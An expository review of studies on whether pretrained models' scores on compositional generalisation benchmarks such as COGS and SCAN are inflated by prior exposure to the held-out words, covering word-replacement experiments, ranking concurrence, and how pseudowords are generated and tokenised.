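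Zheng and Lapata did not report results for the same Transformer without GloVe, so we can't tell whether the embeddings alone gave the model nearly everything that T5 gained from pretraining. They offered GloVe's effect only as a conjecture. Other researchers had already raised the scores of ordinary networks a lot by changing how they trained them. Kim and colleagues themselves noted that several methods solve the lexical items almost perfectly without any pretraining.

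### Later evidence on the mechanism

More direct evidence came from experiments on BERT, an early pretrained model that fills in missing words. In an earlier study, Kim and Smolensky had added new words to BERT, shown it each one in a single context, and trained only the new words' embeddings. After seeing "I saw a wug run" and "that book was very dax", the model usually preferred "wug" in new gaps that needed a noun and "dax" in new gaps that needed an adjective.

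Misra and Kim (2023), in *Abstraction via exemplars?*, tracked these embeddings during training. The embedding of "wug" moved towards those of known nouns, and the embedding of "dax" towards those of known adjectives. Misra and Kim then tested new words without any training, giving them embeddings picked at random from the region where known nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs lie. BERT chose the right kind of word 70% to 93% of the time, depending on the pair of categories, compared with 50% for guessing. So an embedding in the right region is enough to produce much of the right behaviour, even for a word the model was never trained on. But telling a noun from an adjective is a much coarser task than writing a COGS formula.

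Embeddings can also reflect finer distinctions. In *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?* (2023), models learned new nouns from sentences with "spray". The embedding of the new noun for the substance being sprayed ended up closer to mass nouns for plausible substances to spray than to count nouns for plausible targets.

Two studies from 2026 looked at how pretrained models combine a word with its grammatical role. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, approximated the internal representations of seven language models with one formula:

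W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is a vector (a list of numbers) for a word and rᵢ is a vector for its role, such as subject or object. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, Σ adds up the results for all the words, and W and b convert the total into the model's format. If models work roughly like this, words and roles have separate vectors, and a model can put any word it knows into any role.

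To check this, the researchers fitted the formula without certain pairs, such as "scientist" as a subject, and tested it on sentences that contained them. It did far better than it could have if the models stored each pair as a separate unit. But the researchers withheld these pairs only from the formula, and the language models' training data could have included "scientist" in any role. The result therefore shows how models represent familiar words, but not whether they would represent a word the same way if it had appeared in their training data only as a subject.

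In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models do not fully separate a word from its grammatical class. They split a model's representation of a word in a class, such as "walk" used as a verb, into an overall average, a part for the word, a part for the class, and a remainder specific to that word in that class. All six pretrained models they examined had this remainder, and it grew from layer to layer.

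The remainder doesn't prove that a model has stored anything from particular sentences, because a small remainder also appeared in simple networks trained on artificial languages in which no word had special behaviour in any class. The researchers detected it in 45% of those runs, against the 5% expected by chance. The remainder could still be a trace of all the sentences in which a model has read "walk" as a verb. If models keep such traces, reading about hedgehogs as objects could help directly, and not just by placing the word near other nouns.

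In some tasks, knowledge of the word hardly matters. *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?* tested a model on detecting metaphors, after finetuning it on data that contained no examples of certain verbs. When these verbs were hidden in the test sentences, the model's F1 score on them was 0.681, slightly higher than when they were visible, so whatever it knew about them from pretraining was not helping. Hiding verbs that did occur in the finetuning data lowered the score from 0.817 to 0.746. COGS is different because a model can't write a correct formula about a hedgehog if the word is hidden.

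### Is it enough to control the finetuning data?

One objection to the whole argument is that pretraining and the benchmark are different tasks. In pretraining, T5 learned to fill in missing stretches of text, and web pages don't come with COGS formulas. The finetuning data still contains no example that pairs "hedgehog" as an object with the right formula, so the gap between training and test seems intact.

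Kim and colleagues replied that controlling only the finetuning data changes the research question. It tests whether a model can adapt to a new task when some words appear in different positions from those in the finetuning examples. COGS was meant to test whether a learner that understands "X saw Y" also understands "Y saw X" without ever having observed it. In their view, this can't be tested with a model that has already seen direct evidence about "Y saw X", even in plain text without formulas.

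The reply is right about what COGS was for. Someone who only wants a program that turns English into formulas may need only the narrower question answered, since the program will use ordinary words that the pretrained model knows. But a good answer to that question is not evidence that the model combines words in ways it has never read.

The objection does have some force as a claim about how much plain text helps. T5 must have read countless sentences like "The cake on the table burned", yet pretraining raised its accuracy on the structural items in COGS only from 0% to 5%, while its accuracy on the lexical items rose from 51% to 96%. Zheng and Lapata found a likely reason for the failure on subjects with an attached phrase. In every training formula, the agent or theme comes before the preposition, and the models learned to write formulas only in that order, which reading the English sentences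 did not correct.

So plain text can supply what a model is missing about "hedgehog", because the model has already learned from other nouns how to write the formula for a sentence with an object. Plain text doesn't help when the model needs a type of formula it has never written.

### Pretraining without English

A harder result for the argument comes from Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*. If pretraining helps because a model has already met the English words, then pretraining on something other than English should help much less. Orhan finetuned a range of models on COGS and SCAN, including one that had learned only to translate German into French and one pretrained mostly on program code:

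| Model | Pretraining | COGS | SCAN, withheld "jump" |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | None | 32.3% | 0.0% |
| T5 | Mostly English | 83.3% | 93.6% |
| mT5 | 101 languages, less than 5% English | 83.4% | 9.7% |
| CodeT5 | Mostly program code | 82.6% | 5.2% |
| Protein model | Protein sequences | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Translation model | None | 62.7% | 2.9% |
| Translation model | German to French | 83.4% | 62.7% |

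On COGS, the German-French model did as well as the English one. Orhan concluded that the benefits of pretraining carry over between languages, and doubted Furrer and colleagues' earlier suggestion that pretraining mainly helps models substitute similar words for each other. Pretraining on proteins lowered the scores, so the benefit depends on the pretraining data.

The equal scores on COGS are less informative than they look. Four of the pretrained models score just below 86%, which is roughly the most a model can get without solving any structural items. They already solve nearly all the other items, so the benchmark cannot rank them.

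SCAN's "jump" commands leave more room for scores to differ, and the gaps are large. The English T5 scored 93.6%, while mT5, a multilingual model of similar design, scored 9.7%. A version of mT5 more than ten times as large reached only 40%, against 96.1% for an English T5 of that size. We would expect such gaps if knowing the English word "jump" mattered a great deal. But the German-French model reached 62.7% with no English pretraining, which fits that explanation poorly.

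Some of these models had more exposure to the words than their descriptions suggest. CodeT5's pretraining data included some natural language, and several held-out words in COGS are names like Paula and Charlie, which also occur in German and French. But the English words in program code probably don't explain CodeT5's results. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) measured how closely models' internal activity resembles people's brain activity during language processing. A model trained on Python code did little better than an untrained one, although 98% of the words in the test sentences occurred in its training data. A model trained on children's stories with every content word replaced by a made-up one did about as well as a model trained on the original stories. Exposure to sentences seems to matter more than familiar spellings, at least for resemblance to brain activity.

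Pretraining could also help by teaching a model rules that it can later apply to new words. Patel and colleagues showed on a small scale that this is possible. They trained a network on SCAN commands with 50 other verbs, then finetuned it on the original SCAN training set. The network did very badly on "jump" when finetuning could change all of its weights, but almost perfectly when finetuning could change only the embeddings and the output layer, apparently because it then only had to fit "jump" into a system it had already learned. A model that has learned from German and French how subjects and objects work may have a similar advantage in English.

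Orhan's results therefore rule out the simplest version of the exposure account, that pretraining helps only because the model has already seen the words. They don't show that COGS is a sound test of pretrained models, because two models can reach the same score in different ways. The German-French model may have had to learn "hedgehog" from one sentence, but the English T5 did not.

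## What happened when the English words in COGS and SCAN were replaced?

To measure how much earlier exposure contributed to T5's score on COGS, Kim and colleagues replaced "hedgehog" and the other held-out words with items that T5 could not have seen in pretraining. They then finetuned and tested the model on COGS again. A model that had learned to use "hedgehog" from the COGS training set alone should have done just as well with the replacements, but T5's accuracy fell from 83% to between 6% and 69%, depending on the kind of replacement.

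Every replacement completely removed T5's earlier exposure to the held-out words. If only exposure mattered, they should all have lowered the score by about the same amount. The drops varied, so at least some replacements must have added other difficulties.

### Random strings and new embeddings

The simpler kind of replacement was a string of random letters. The researchers made four sets of strings by combining two lengths, short (7 to 14 letters) and long (15 to 29), with two letter patterns. The letters were either completely random, as in "dvalcxw", or alternated between consonants and vowels to make the string pronounceable, as in "bahufowu". T5's tokeniser splits such a string into pieces, some of them single letters. T5 already has a trained embedding for each piece, so only their combination is new.

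A random string could still occur on the web by accident, so the researchers searched C4, the collection of web pages used to pretrain T5, and made sure that it contained none of their strings. Researchers can't run this check on a model whose pretraining data is secret.

The other kind of replacement was a new token, which the researchers added to T5's vocabulary after pretraining, so no search is necessary. A new token needs a starting embedding, and the researchers tried random numbers, the average of all T5's existing embeddings with some noise added, and embeddings that were in T5's table but never used in pretraining.

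Each of the 21 held-out words got its own replacement in both the sentence and the formula. "Emma liked the hedgehog" became "Emma liked the bahufowu", and `*hedgehog(x3)` in the formula became `*bahufowu(x3)`. All the other words stayed in English.

The researchers finetuned T5-base, the second-smallest version of T5, for 300,000 steps, or about 400 passes through the COGS training set. They trained for this long because earlier work had found that generalisation can keep improving after ordinary test scores have levelled off. They repeated the run five times for each kind of replacement. They also checked that the models got the training sentences with the replaced words exactly right, because a model that hasn't learned its one training sentence containing "bahufowu" has no basis for using the word anywhere else.

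The table shows the average accuracy. The last column, Test-Lex, is an extra test set that the next part explains.

| Replacement for the held-out words | All 21 gaps | Lexical items only | Test-Lex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (English words) | 83.3% | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| Long random string ("rkijtgjqamjtwsmcbi") | 68.1% | 78.6% | 78.3% |
| Short random string ("dvalcxw") | 69.2% | 79.8% | 75.0% |
| Long pronounceable string ("tayutenotipevobe") | 69.0% | 79.5% | 73.9% |
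| Short pronounceable string ("bahufowu") | 64.2% | 74.0% | 69.9% |
| New embedding, random start | 32.3% | 36.8% | 79.3% |
| New embedding, average start | 6.0% | 7.0% | 37.9% |
| New embedding, unused start | 5.9% | 6.8% | 40.4% |

Every version scored at least 99.8% on ordinary COGS test sentences, which contain none of the held-out words, so the replacements did not stop T5 from learning the rest of the benchmark. Too little training doesn't explain the lower scores either, since the model with English words was finetuned for only 60,000 steps.

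Kim and colleagues call the drop from the original score of 83% "overestimation due to uncontrolled lexical exposure". The overestimation is 14 to 19 points when measured with the strings and about 51 points when measured with randomly initialized new embeddings.

### What Test-Lex adds

T5 could fail on a sentence like "The girl saw the bahufowu" because "bahufowu" is an odd word, or because it never appeared in that position in the training set. Only the second would be a failure of the kind of generalisation that COGS was meant to test.

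To separate the two, the researchers wrote 12,000 new test sentences, called Test-Lex, that use the held-out words only in the kinds of context where they appeared in training. If the training sentence is "The bahufowu ate the cake", Test-Lex might include "The bahufowu ate the donut". The word is just as odd as in the generalisation set, but its position is familiar. If T5 does well on Test-Lex but badly on the lexical generalisation items, the new position must be the problem.

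When the English words were replaced with strings, T5's accuracy fell from 97% to between 70% and 78% on Test-Lex, and from 96% to between 74% and 80% on the lexical generalisation items. For all four sets of strings, T5 did at least as well when the string was in a new position as when it was in a familiar one, so the difficulty of handling odd strings is enough to explain the whole drop.

The researchers' own figures suggest that once T5 can use "bahufowu" as a subject, it can use it as an object about equally well, though they did not draw this conclusion. They presented the drop of 14 to 19 points as evidence that earlier studies had overestimated generalisation, and discussed Test-Lex only in connection with the new embeddings. The 12,000 sentences in Test-Lex don't match the 18,000 lexical generalisation items one for one, so a difference of a few points in either direction means little,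 but a large failure to generalise would still have shown up.

Exposure still had an effect. *MAGNIFICo* (2023), a study of how models pick up new word meanings, points out that some of the SCAN and COGS experiments also test whether a model can learn a new word from a single example. T5 had already seen "hedgehog" in pretraining, but "bahufowu" was new to it, and it got that word wrong in 22% to 30% of the Test-Lex sentences, even though they closely resembled the example it had learned. The original score therefore overstated how well T5 learns a word from one sentence, but it is much less clear that it overstated how well T5 can use a word in a new position.

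The strings may also be hard because T5 has to copy them into the formula letter for letter, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. But copying errors are probably not the main problem, because the long strings were no harder than the short ones.

### Why new embeddings did so much worse

With new, randomly initialised embeddings, T5 scored 79% on Test-Lex, about the same as with the best strings, but only 37% on the lexical generalisation items. It had learned to use the new words in familiar positions but mostly failed to use them in new ones. This 42-point gap is the strongest evidence in the study for a failure of generalisation, because the oddness of the words can't explain it.

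About 97% of T5's answers to the lexical items contained at least one of the new tokens, so the model wasn't simply avoiding them when it wrote its formulas, and its answers were wrong in some other way.

More likely, the rest of the network could not process the new embeddings well, because pretraining had not placed them near those of similar words. The pieces of "bahufowu" have embeddings that T5 learned to process in pretraining. A randomly initialized embedding can lie anywhere, and finetuning may move it just far enough to get one training sentence and others very like it right. McCoy and colleagues suggest a compatible explanation in their discussion of the hedgehog problem, which is that networks might form compositional representations only for the combinations of word and role that appeared in training. Neither explanation has direct support from this experiment, since the researchers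 did not report where the new embeddings ended up.

The other two starting points did even worse, scoring about 7% on the lexical items. This is surprising for the average of existing embeddings, which is meant to keep a new embedding close to the existing ones. Perhaps all 21 new embeddings then start at nearly the same point, so T5 has to learn to distinguish them as well as how to use them. The fall to 38% on Test-Lex is consistent with this guess, but the researchers did not test it.

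The paper also contradicts itself about these results. It later says that a follow-up experiment used random numbers because random and average starting points "did not differ meaningfully", but its table gives 32% for one and 6% for the other.

The contradiction hides a problem with the whole method. T5 had no earlier exposure to any of the three kinds of new embedding, so exposure can't explain why it scored five times as high with one as with the others. The figure of 51 points would have been 77 with different starting values. A score that depends this much on an arbitrary technical choice is a poor estimate of what T5 would have scored on COGS if it had never been trained on the word "hedgehog".

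Kim and colleagues treat the variation itself as a finding. A system that applied rules to symbols would do equally well whatever the symbols looked like, as long as it had learned the training sentences, but T5 doesn't. They recommend choosing a replacement to suit the question. Strings are suitable for testing how a model will handle unfamiliar words in ordinary use, and they resemble the made-up words that psychologists use with children. New embeddings are suitable when someone plans to add tokens to a model. A researcher who wants to know whether a network works like a symbolic system should try both and see whether the results agree. Kim and colleagues say they don't know what the equivalent of a new embedding would be for a human learner.

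### Does more pretraining make the problem worse?

In the same study, the researchers also claim that pretraining harms generalisation with new embeddings, and that more pretraining harms it more. They pretrained T5-small, an even smaller version of the model, on different amounts of Wikipedia text. They then finetuned each resulting model on COGS with new, randomly initialised embeddings and compared the results with those of the published T5-small.

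| Pretraining tokens | Source | All 21 gaps | Lexical items only | Test-Lex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.9% | 87.4% | 90.2% |
| 1 million | Wikipedia | 67.8% | 79.1% | 83.4% |
| 5 million | Wikipedia | 60.2% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| 25 million | Wikipedia | 53.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% |
| 50 million | Wikipedia | 51.6% | 60.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 million | Wikipedia | 78.7% | 91.8% | 94.2% |
| 1 billion | Wikipedia | 72.2% | 84.2% | 88.3% |
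| 1 trillion | C4 | 27.9% | 32.6% | 80.2% |

The two ends of the table support the claim, but the middle doesn't. The model with no pretraining scored 75% and the fully pretrained one 28%. In between, accuracy fell to 52% at 50 million tokens, then rose to 79% at 100 million, which is higher than with no pretraining. The correlation between accuracy and the amount of pretraining was only −0.29 (p = .07), which misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

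The researchers put more weight on the gap between Test-Lex and the lexical generalisation items, which did grow significantly with the amount of pretraining (a correlation of 0.45, p < .01). But this trend comes almost entirely from the model with the most pretraining, which had a gap of 48 points, while every other model had a gap of between 2 and 8. The researchers had not trained that model, and it had a thousand times as much pretraining as the next one down, from a different corpus. Any of these differences could have contributed to its larger gap.

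The test also may not have been equivalent for the model with no pretraining. All of that model's embeddings start as random numbers, including the 21 new ones, whereas in a pretrained model the new embeddings are the only ones that pretraining didn't change. The comparison may therefore show that pretraining makes a network rely on trained embeddings, which is a narrower claim than that pretraining damages its ability to combine words.

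Later research on other models supports the narrower claim. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) examined saved copies of BERT-style models from successive points in training. This design is cleaner because the corpus and architecture stay the same and only the amount of training changes. They filled both gaps in the sentence "The ... is ..." with random embeddings, as if the sentence were "the gluck is wug". They then tested whether a small classifier, trained on the model's internal representations of real nouns and adjectives, could identify which of the two was the noun.

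Early in pretraining, the classifier could often identify the type of a word that had a random embedding, so the model must have been inferring the type from the word's position. By the end of pretraining, accuracy had dropped to chance. The researchers also tried sentences with real words in the wrong places, like "The happy is dog". As training went on, the models' representations depended more on what kind of word "happy" usually is and less on its position. The researchers found the same loss of ability with random embeddings in Pythia-1.4B, a model that predicts text from left to right.

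Anand and colleagues then showed that the loss is avoidable, at least in small models trained on an artificial task. They reset all the embeddings to random numbers every 1,000 steps, so that the networks could never rely on their contents. These networks handled unseen tokens almost perfectly. They also finetuned GPT-2 large while temporarily swapping about 10% of the tokens for random embeddings, and the model became much better at simple syllogisms in which one term was a random embedding.

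These experiments make it more plausible that long pretraining did hurt the performance of the published T5-small. They don't show by how much, because the new embeddings in the BERT experiment were untrained, while those in COGS were each trained on one sentence.

### The same replacement in SCAN and GeoQuery

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, repeated the experiment with strings on COGS and extended it to the version of SCAN that withholds "turn left" and to GeoQuery, a set of human-written questions about US geography, each paired with a database query. They split GeoQuery into training and test sets in two ways, one random and the other a harder split called TMCD, which makes the combinations in the two sets as different as possible.

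They also compared more kinds of model. T5 and BART are pretrained. The other four learned only from the benchmark: a Transformer, two recurrent networks, and Neural-BTG, which has built-in grammatical structure and was designed for compositional tasks. Each cell below gives the accuracy with English words, followed after the arrow by the accuracies with pronounceable and random strings.

| Model | COGS | SCAN, "turn left" | GeoQuery, random division | GeoQuery, TMCD |
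|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (pretrained) | 82.9 → 50.0 / 48.0 | 70.3 → 20.0 / 17.7 | 92.5 → 89.4 / 88.8 | 54.1 → 43.3 / 43.1 |
| BART (pretrained) | 78.6 → 44.5 / 33.5 | 63.1 → 37.7 / 23.9 | 89.2 → 84.2 / 79.9 | 48.2 → 40.8 / 41.4 |
| Transformer | 56.1 → 57.6 / 56.6 | 64.8 → 60.4 / 61.9 | 82.3 → 80.5 / 82.7 | 37.9 → 37.5 / 37.6 |
| One-way recurrent network | 21.3 → 22.6 / 22.3 | 61.1 → 69.4 / 59.0 | 74.0 → 76.7 / 77.1 | 35.8 → 35.9 / 35.5 |
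| Two-way recurrent network | 14.8 → 10.1 / 14.7 | 34.1 → 42.8 / 43.5 | 78.9 → 78.9 / 78.6 | 37.1 → 36.7 / 37.7 |
| Neural-BTG | 2.8 → 0.0 / 0.0 | 8.9 → 3.5 / 2.4 | 79.0 → 69.0 / 65.8 | 36.9 → 34.3 / 35.3 |

Both pretrained models lost accuracy on every benchmark, while the accuracy of the plain Transformer and the recurrent networks stayed about the same. The exposure account predicts this, since the English words and the strings that replaced them are equally new to a network without pretraining. Including these networks as controls makes the experiment stronger than one on T5 alone, because their results show that the strings did not make the benchmarks harder for all models.

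Replacing words with unfamiliar strings can make a model do worse even if it had no pretraining. Neural-BTG had none, yet it lost 10 to 13 points on GeoQuery's random split, more than T5 or BART did. Sun and colleagues wrote that models without pretraining did not drop, which is true of the other three. One possible cause of Neural-BTG's drop is its vocabulary of only a few hundred pieces, which may have forced it to break each unfamiliar string into a long sequence.

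GeoQuery's random division doesn't deliberately withhold any words from any contexts, so a model needs no special ability to generalise. T5 still lost 3 to 4 points and BART lost 5 to 9. Part of the loss from using strings therefore doesn't come from withheld contexts, which agrees with the Test-Lex results. The study had no equivalent of Test-Lex, so it can't show how much of T5's much larger loss on SCAN came from the same source.

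The sizes of the losses are uncertain too. T5 scored about 50% on COGS with strings here, against 64% to 69% in the original experiment. Yet both teams based their training on Orhan's and got almost the same score with English words. The very long finetuning in the original experiment may have contributed to the higher scores. On SCAN, scores varied a lot between training runs. BART's average of 63.1% with English words had a standard deviation of 19 points, so its loss is less certain than T5's.

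Spacing can affect scores on COGS, because the benchmark requires an exact match and T5 tends to put spaces in slightly different places. Sun and colleagues found that T5 would have scored zero on all of COGS under a strict comparison, so they ignored differences in spacing. When a replacement changes how the tokeniser splits a sentence, a strict comparison could count a harmless space as a failure to generalise.

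The best-known part of SCAN withholds "jump", and pretraining seemed to help most there. With English words, T5 scored 95.0% on it, and none of the other five models scored above 0.4%. The paper lists versions of this test with strings among its datasets but gives no scores for them.

### Changes in the ranking

People often use benchmarks to rank models, and for that purpose a loss of accuracy matters only if it changes the ranking. Replacing the English words with strings changed the ranking on both benchmarks. T5 beat the plain Transformer on COGS by 27 points with the English words but lost to it by 8 points with the strings. On SCAN's "turn left" test, T5 fell from first place to fifth out of six.

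Sun and colleagues measured such changes with a quantity called concurrence. For two tests D₁ and D₂, a set of models A and a scoring rule Eval, it is

CONCUR(D₁, D₂; A, Eval) = CORR(P₁, P₂)

where P₁ and P₂ are the models' scores on the two tests and CORR is a measure of correlation. They used Kendall's τ, which looks only at the order of the scores. To compute it, one takes every pair of models and checks whether both tests put the same one ahead. If there are no ties, τ is the number of pairs on which the tests agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

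Six models make 15 pairs. By the average scores in the table, 13 pairs are in the same order whether COGS uses English words or pronounceable strings. In the other two, the Transformer scores below T5 and BART with English words but above them with pronounceable strings. This gives a τ of (13 − 2) / 15, or about 0.73. The researchers report 0.59, probably because their figure also reflects differences between training runs.

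To judge whether a value is high, they compared each test with itself across different training runs. The average was only 0.76, so they treated anything from 0.7 upwards as high agreement. No benchmark reached this level of agreement with its own modified version:

| Benchmark | English words against pronounceable strings | English words against random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery, random division | 0.69 | 0.54 |
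| GeoQuery, TMCD | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| COGS | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 0.29 | 0.23 |

These values are still higher than those between most pairs of different benchmarks. Across 18 tests of compositional generalisation, all with their original words, the average value for a pair was 0.22, and only 10 of 153 pairs reached 0.7. Such low values are a problem for construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If all these tests measured the same ability, they should rank models in mostly the same order.

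The researchers hoped that removing lexical exposure would make the benchmarks agree more closely, and concluded that it can, but their evidence is thin. Among the tests whose words they replaced, average concurrence fell from 0.49 to 0.41. It rose only when they left out SCAN, and then only from 0.63 to 0.66. They also report that many more pairs of tests reached 0.7 after the change, but the modified tests added many new pairs to the count. Uncontrolled exposure clearly affects which model scores highest, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason these benchmarks disagree.

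### Larger and newer models

All these results come from models that are old and very small by current standards. T5-base has about 220 million parameters and T5-small about 60 million. Neither study shows how the same replacements would affect a current model. A larger model may well be better at learning a word from one example or copying an odd string, in which case its performance would drop less.

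Kim and colleagues obtained COGS results for larger versions of T5, but only with the English words. The largest, T5-xxl, answered 97.4% of the lexical items and 0.6% of the structural ones correctly. The larger models did almost no better than the smaller ones on either type, although the lexical score had little room to rise.

Researchers have continued to finetune newer models on COGS with its original vocabulary. Linzen, who co-created COGS and co-wrote the critique of it, is an author of two such studies. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, found that models with more layers did better on COGS, with almost all of the improvement on the lexical items. They acknowledged that the words' presence in the pretraining data might have affected the results, and pointed to word replacement as a remedy.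 Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, also kept the English words. The largest models in both studies had 374 million parameters.

An, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *How Do In-Context Examples Affect Compositional Generalization?*, ran a related test on much larger models, including OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter davinci. They put ten solved examples adapted from COGS into the prompt, followed by a new sentence, without finetuning the models. The examples covered every word in the new sentence but not the combination it tested. With well-chosen examples, the best model, code-davinci-002, got 99.8% of the items that put a known word in a new grammatical role right.

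In these examples, the formula normally repeats each English word in capitals, so that "cat" becomes CAT. The researchers replaced the words in the formulas with random letters, so that "cat" might become MXR, and left the sentences in English. Accuracy dropped sharply in all three models they tested this way. The models also made more mistakes in the brackets and commas, even though these hadn't changed. The unfamiliar words apparently made it harder for the models to get the structure right, as well as the vocabulary.

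This test differs from the one given to T5, though, because the input still contained words like "cat" that the models knew from pretraining. They could no longer produce the output word by capitalizing the input word, and had to find each code word in the examples instead. Some of the drop must come from that extra step. The experiment shows that models hundreds of times the size of T5-base were also sensitive to the choice of words, but not how much of their original score came from having seen those words before.

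## How are pseudowords made, and what can go wrong with them?

The strings that replaced "hedgehog" in COGS were made either by picking letters at random or by alternating consonants with vowels. Psychologists have needed invented words for much longer, and they usually want ones that could pass for real. In a lexical decision task, for example, a person has to decide as quickly as possible whether a string of letters is a word. If the invented strings all look like "dzgls", people can just check for a vowel instead of reading. *UniPseudo* (New, Bourgin et al., 2023) therefore uses "pseudoword" only for strings that look like words of the language. By that standard, "dvalcxw" isn't a pseudoword and "bahufowu" is a borderline case.

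### From a changed letter to a generator

For a long time, researchers made pseudowords by changing a letter or two of a real word, turning "clean" into "cleam". Readers can often recognise the original, especially if it is long, as with "addomen" (from "abdomen"). The method is still in use. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* made its test words by changing the first consonant of existing ones.

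The ARC Nonword Database contains 358,534 one-syllable strings, made by combining English sounds according to rules about which can go together and then working out how to spell the results. However, 48,534 of the strings sound exactly like real words.

Wuggy, a free program, makes a pseudoword from a real word that the researcher supplies. It divides the syllables of a language into smaller parts, such as the opening "b" of "bat", and recombines them. It looks for a combination whose parts are about as frequent as those of the supplied word and follow one another about as often. If it finds none, it gradually relaxes these limits. In *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (Bunzeck and Zarrieß, 2025), Wuggy turned "sending" into "monding". *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) used it to turn 750 sentences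 into nonsense, and dropped any sentence with a word that the program couldn't match even on looser settings.

UniPseudo, a newer program by New and colleagues, builds a string from overlapping groups of three letters. The researcher supplies a list of real words of the same length, preferably at least 100. The program picks an opening group at random, with common groups more likely to come up. The next group has to begin with the last two letters of the previous one, and has to occupy the same position in some word on the list. This is how it made "tensus" from six-letter French words:

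| Step | Group chosen | Source word | String so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ten | **ten**nis | ten |
| 2 | ens | p**ens**ée | tens |
| 3 | nsu | co**nsu**l | tensu |
| 4 | sus | des**sus** | tensus |

The program can start from any list, so it can imitate a particular kind of word. Given a list of French present participles, which end in "-ant", it will produce only pseudowords with that ending.

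New and colleagues compared 100 French pseudowords from each of three generators. Of UniPseudo's 100, 32 were one letter away from a real word and 19 consisted of a real root plus an affix, compared with 6 and 7 of Wuggy's. They count this in UniPseudo's favour because it makes the pseudowords harder to tell from real words. For testing a language model, it is probably a disadvantage. Web text is full of typing errors, so a model may well treat a string one letter away from a real word as a misspelling and use what it knows about that word, which the pseudoword was meant to prevent.

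### Strings that turn out to be words

"Tensus" is also a Latin word meaning "stretched", and the web text used to train models probably includes some Latin. Pseudowords often turn out to be real words. UniPseudo's published examples of invented English verbs include "railed" and "yelped". Bunzeck and Zarrieß give "moggie" as an example of a nonexistent English word, but in Britain it is an everyday word for a cat. The instructions for *fake_Wuggy*, which uses the same method as Wuggy, include a warning to check its output for real words.

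The usual remedy is to check by hand. New and colleagues recommend generating about 150 strings to get 50 good ones. *Verbing Weirds Language (Models)* (2024) had a native-speaker linguist review UniPseudo's output and remove strings that were too close to English words or too unlike them, which left 49. But a person can only catch the words they know, and a language model has a larger vocabulary than any linguist.

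### Has the model seen the string before?

A string that is in no dictionary can still appear on the web as a username, product code or typing error. When a model's pretraining data is secret, researchers can't search it for the string, and a web search is a poor substitute because it doesn't cover the same pages.

Longer strings make an accidental match less likely. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible strings of eight letters, but only 21⁴ × 5⁴, or about 122 million, alternate consonants and vowels like "bahufowu". That number is small compared with the amount of text in a modern training set, so some of these strings will occur there by chance. With 16 letters, about 15 quadrillion strings fit that pattern, and a chance match is very unlikely. T5 was no less accurate on COGS with the longer strings than with the shorter ones.

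Making a pseudoword longer doesn't keep it unfamiliar once it has been published. "Wug" is familiar, and so is "dax", which machine learning papers have used as a stock example for years. Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" has the same problem, because Humpty Dumpty explains several of its words in the same book ("slithy" means "lithe and slimy").

Newer pseudowords can also end up in training data. Kim and colleagues printed "Emma liked the bahufowu" with its logical form in their 2022 paper. If a model's training data includes that paper, it contains "bahufowu" in the withheld context, along with the correct answer. Their test was sound for T5, whose training data is older than the paper, but anyone repeating it on a current model should generate new strings.

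A researcher with access to a model's weights can avoid using strings. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) used a reserved token, a vocabulary entry that never occurs in the training data. The researchers gave it embeddings statistically close to those of real words, then varied one component that carries information about sound. They asked three models to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...", with the token in the gap. Changing that component strongly shifted all three models' choice between "a" and "an". The reserved token may have worked better than the unused embeddings in COGS because its embeddings were close to those of real words, though choosing between "a" and "an" is also a much easier task.

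### What the tokeniser does to a pseudoword

A tokeniser usually keeps a common word whole and splits a rare one into pieces, and where it splits depends on which sequences of letters are frequent in its training text. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, give some examples from GPT-4o:

| String | Type | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| glass | English word | glass |
| glitter | English word | gl + itter |
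| glisten | English word | g + listen |
| mesetta | Italian pseudoword | mes + etta |
| silargloipe | Italian pseudoword | sil + arg + lo + ipe |

A generator that matches a pseudoword to a real word in letters and syllables doesn't match their token counts. If a test replaces "glass" with a pseudoword of the same length, the model may have to read and write three tokens instead of one, and its score may fall for that reason alone.

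Bunzeck and Zarrieß measured how much tokenisation affects a model's handling of invented words. They used Wuggy to make an invented partner for each of 2,000 English words, half common and half rare, and checked whether models gave the real word a higher probability. For comparison, they trained small models that read one character at a time, so both words in a pair always had the same number of tokens. With an ordinary tokeniser, the invented word was more often the one with more tokens.

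| Largest model of each type, trained on 10 million words | Common words, alone | Rare words, alone | Common words, in a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads characters | 99.0% | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| Reads tokens | 83.6% | 68.6% | 92.7% |

One version of GPT-2 with an ordinary tokeniser scored only 35.6% on common words, so it usually chose the invented word over the real one. The largest token-based model tested, with 1.4 billion parameters, got 87.8% of the common words right when they appeared alone and about 98% when they appeared in a sentence. A tester who wants a token-based model to treat a pseudoword as a unit should therefore put it in a sentence. All these models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers did not test whether larger ones have the same difficulty.

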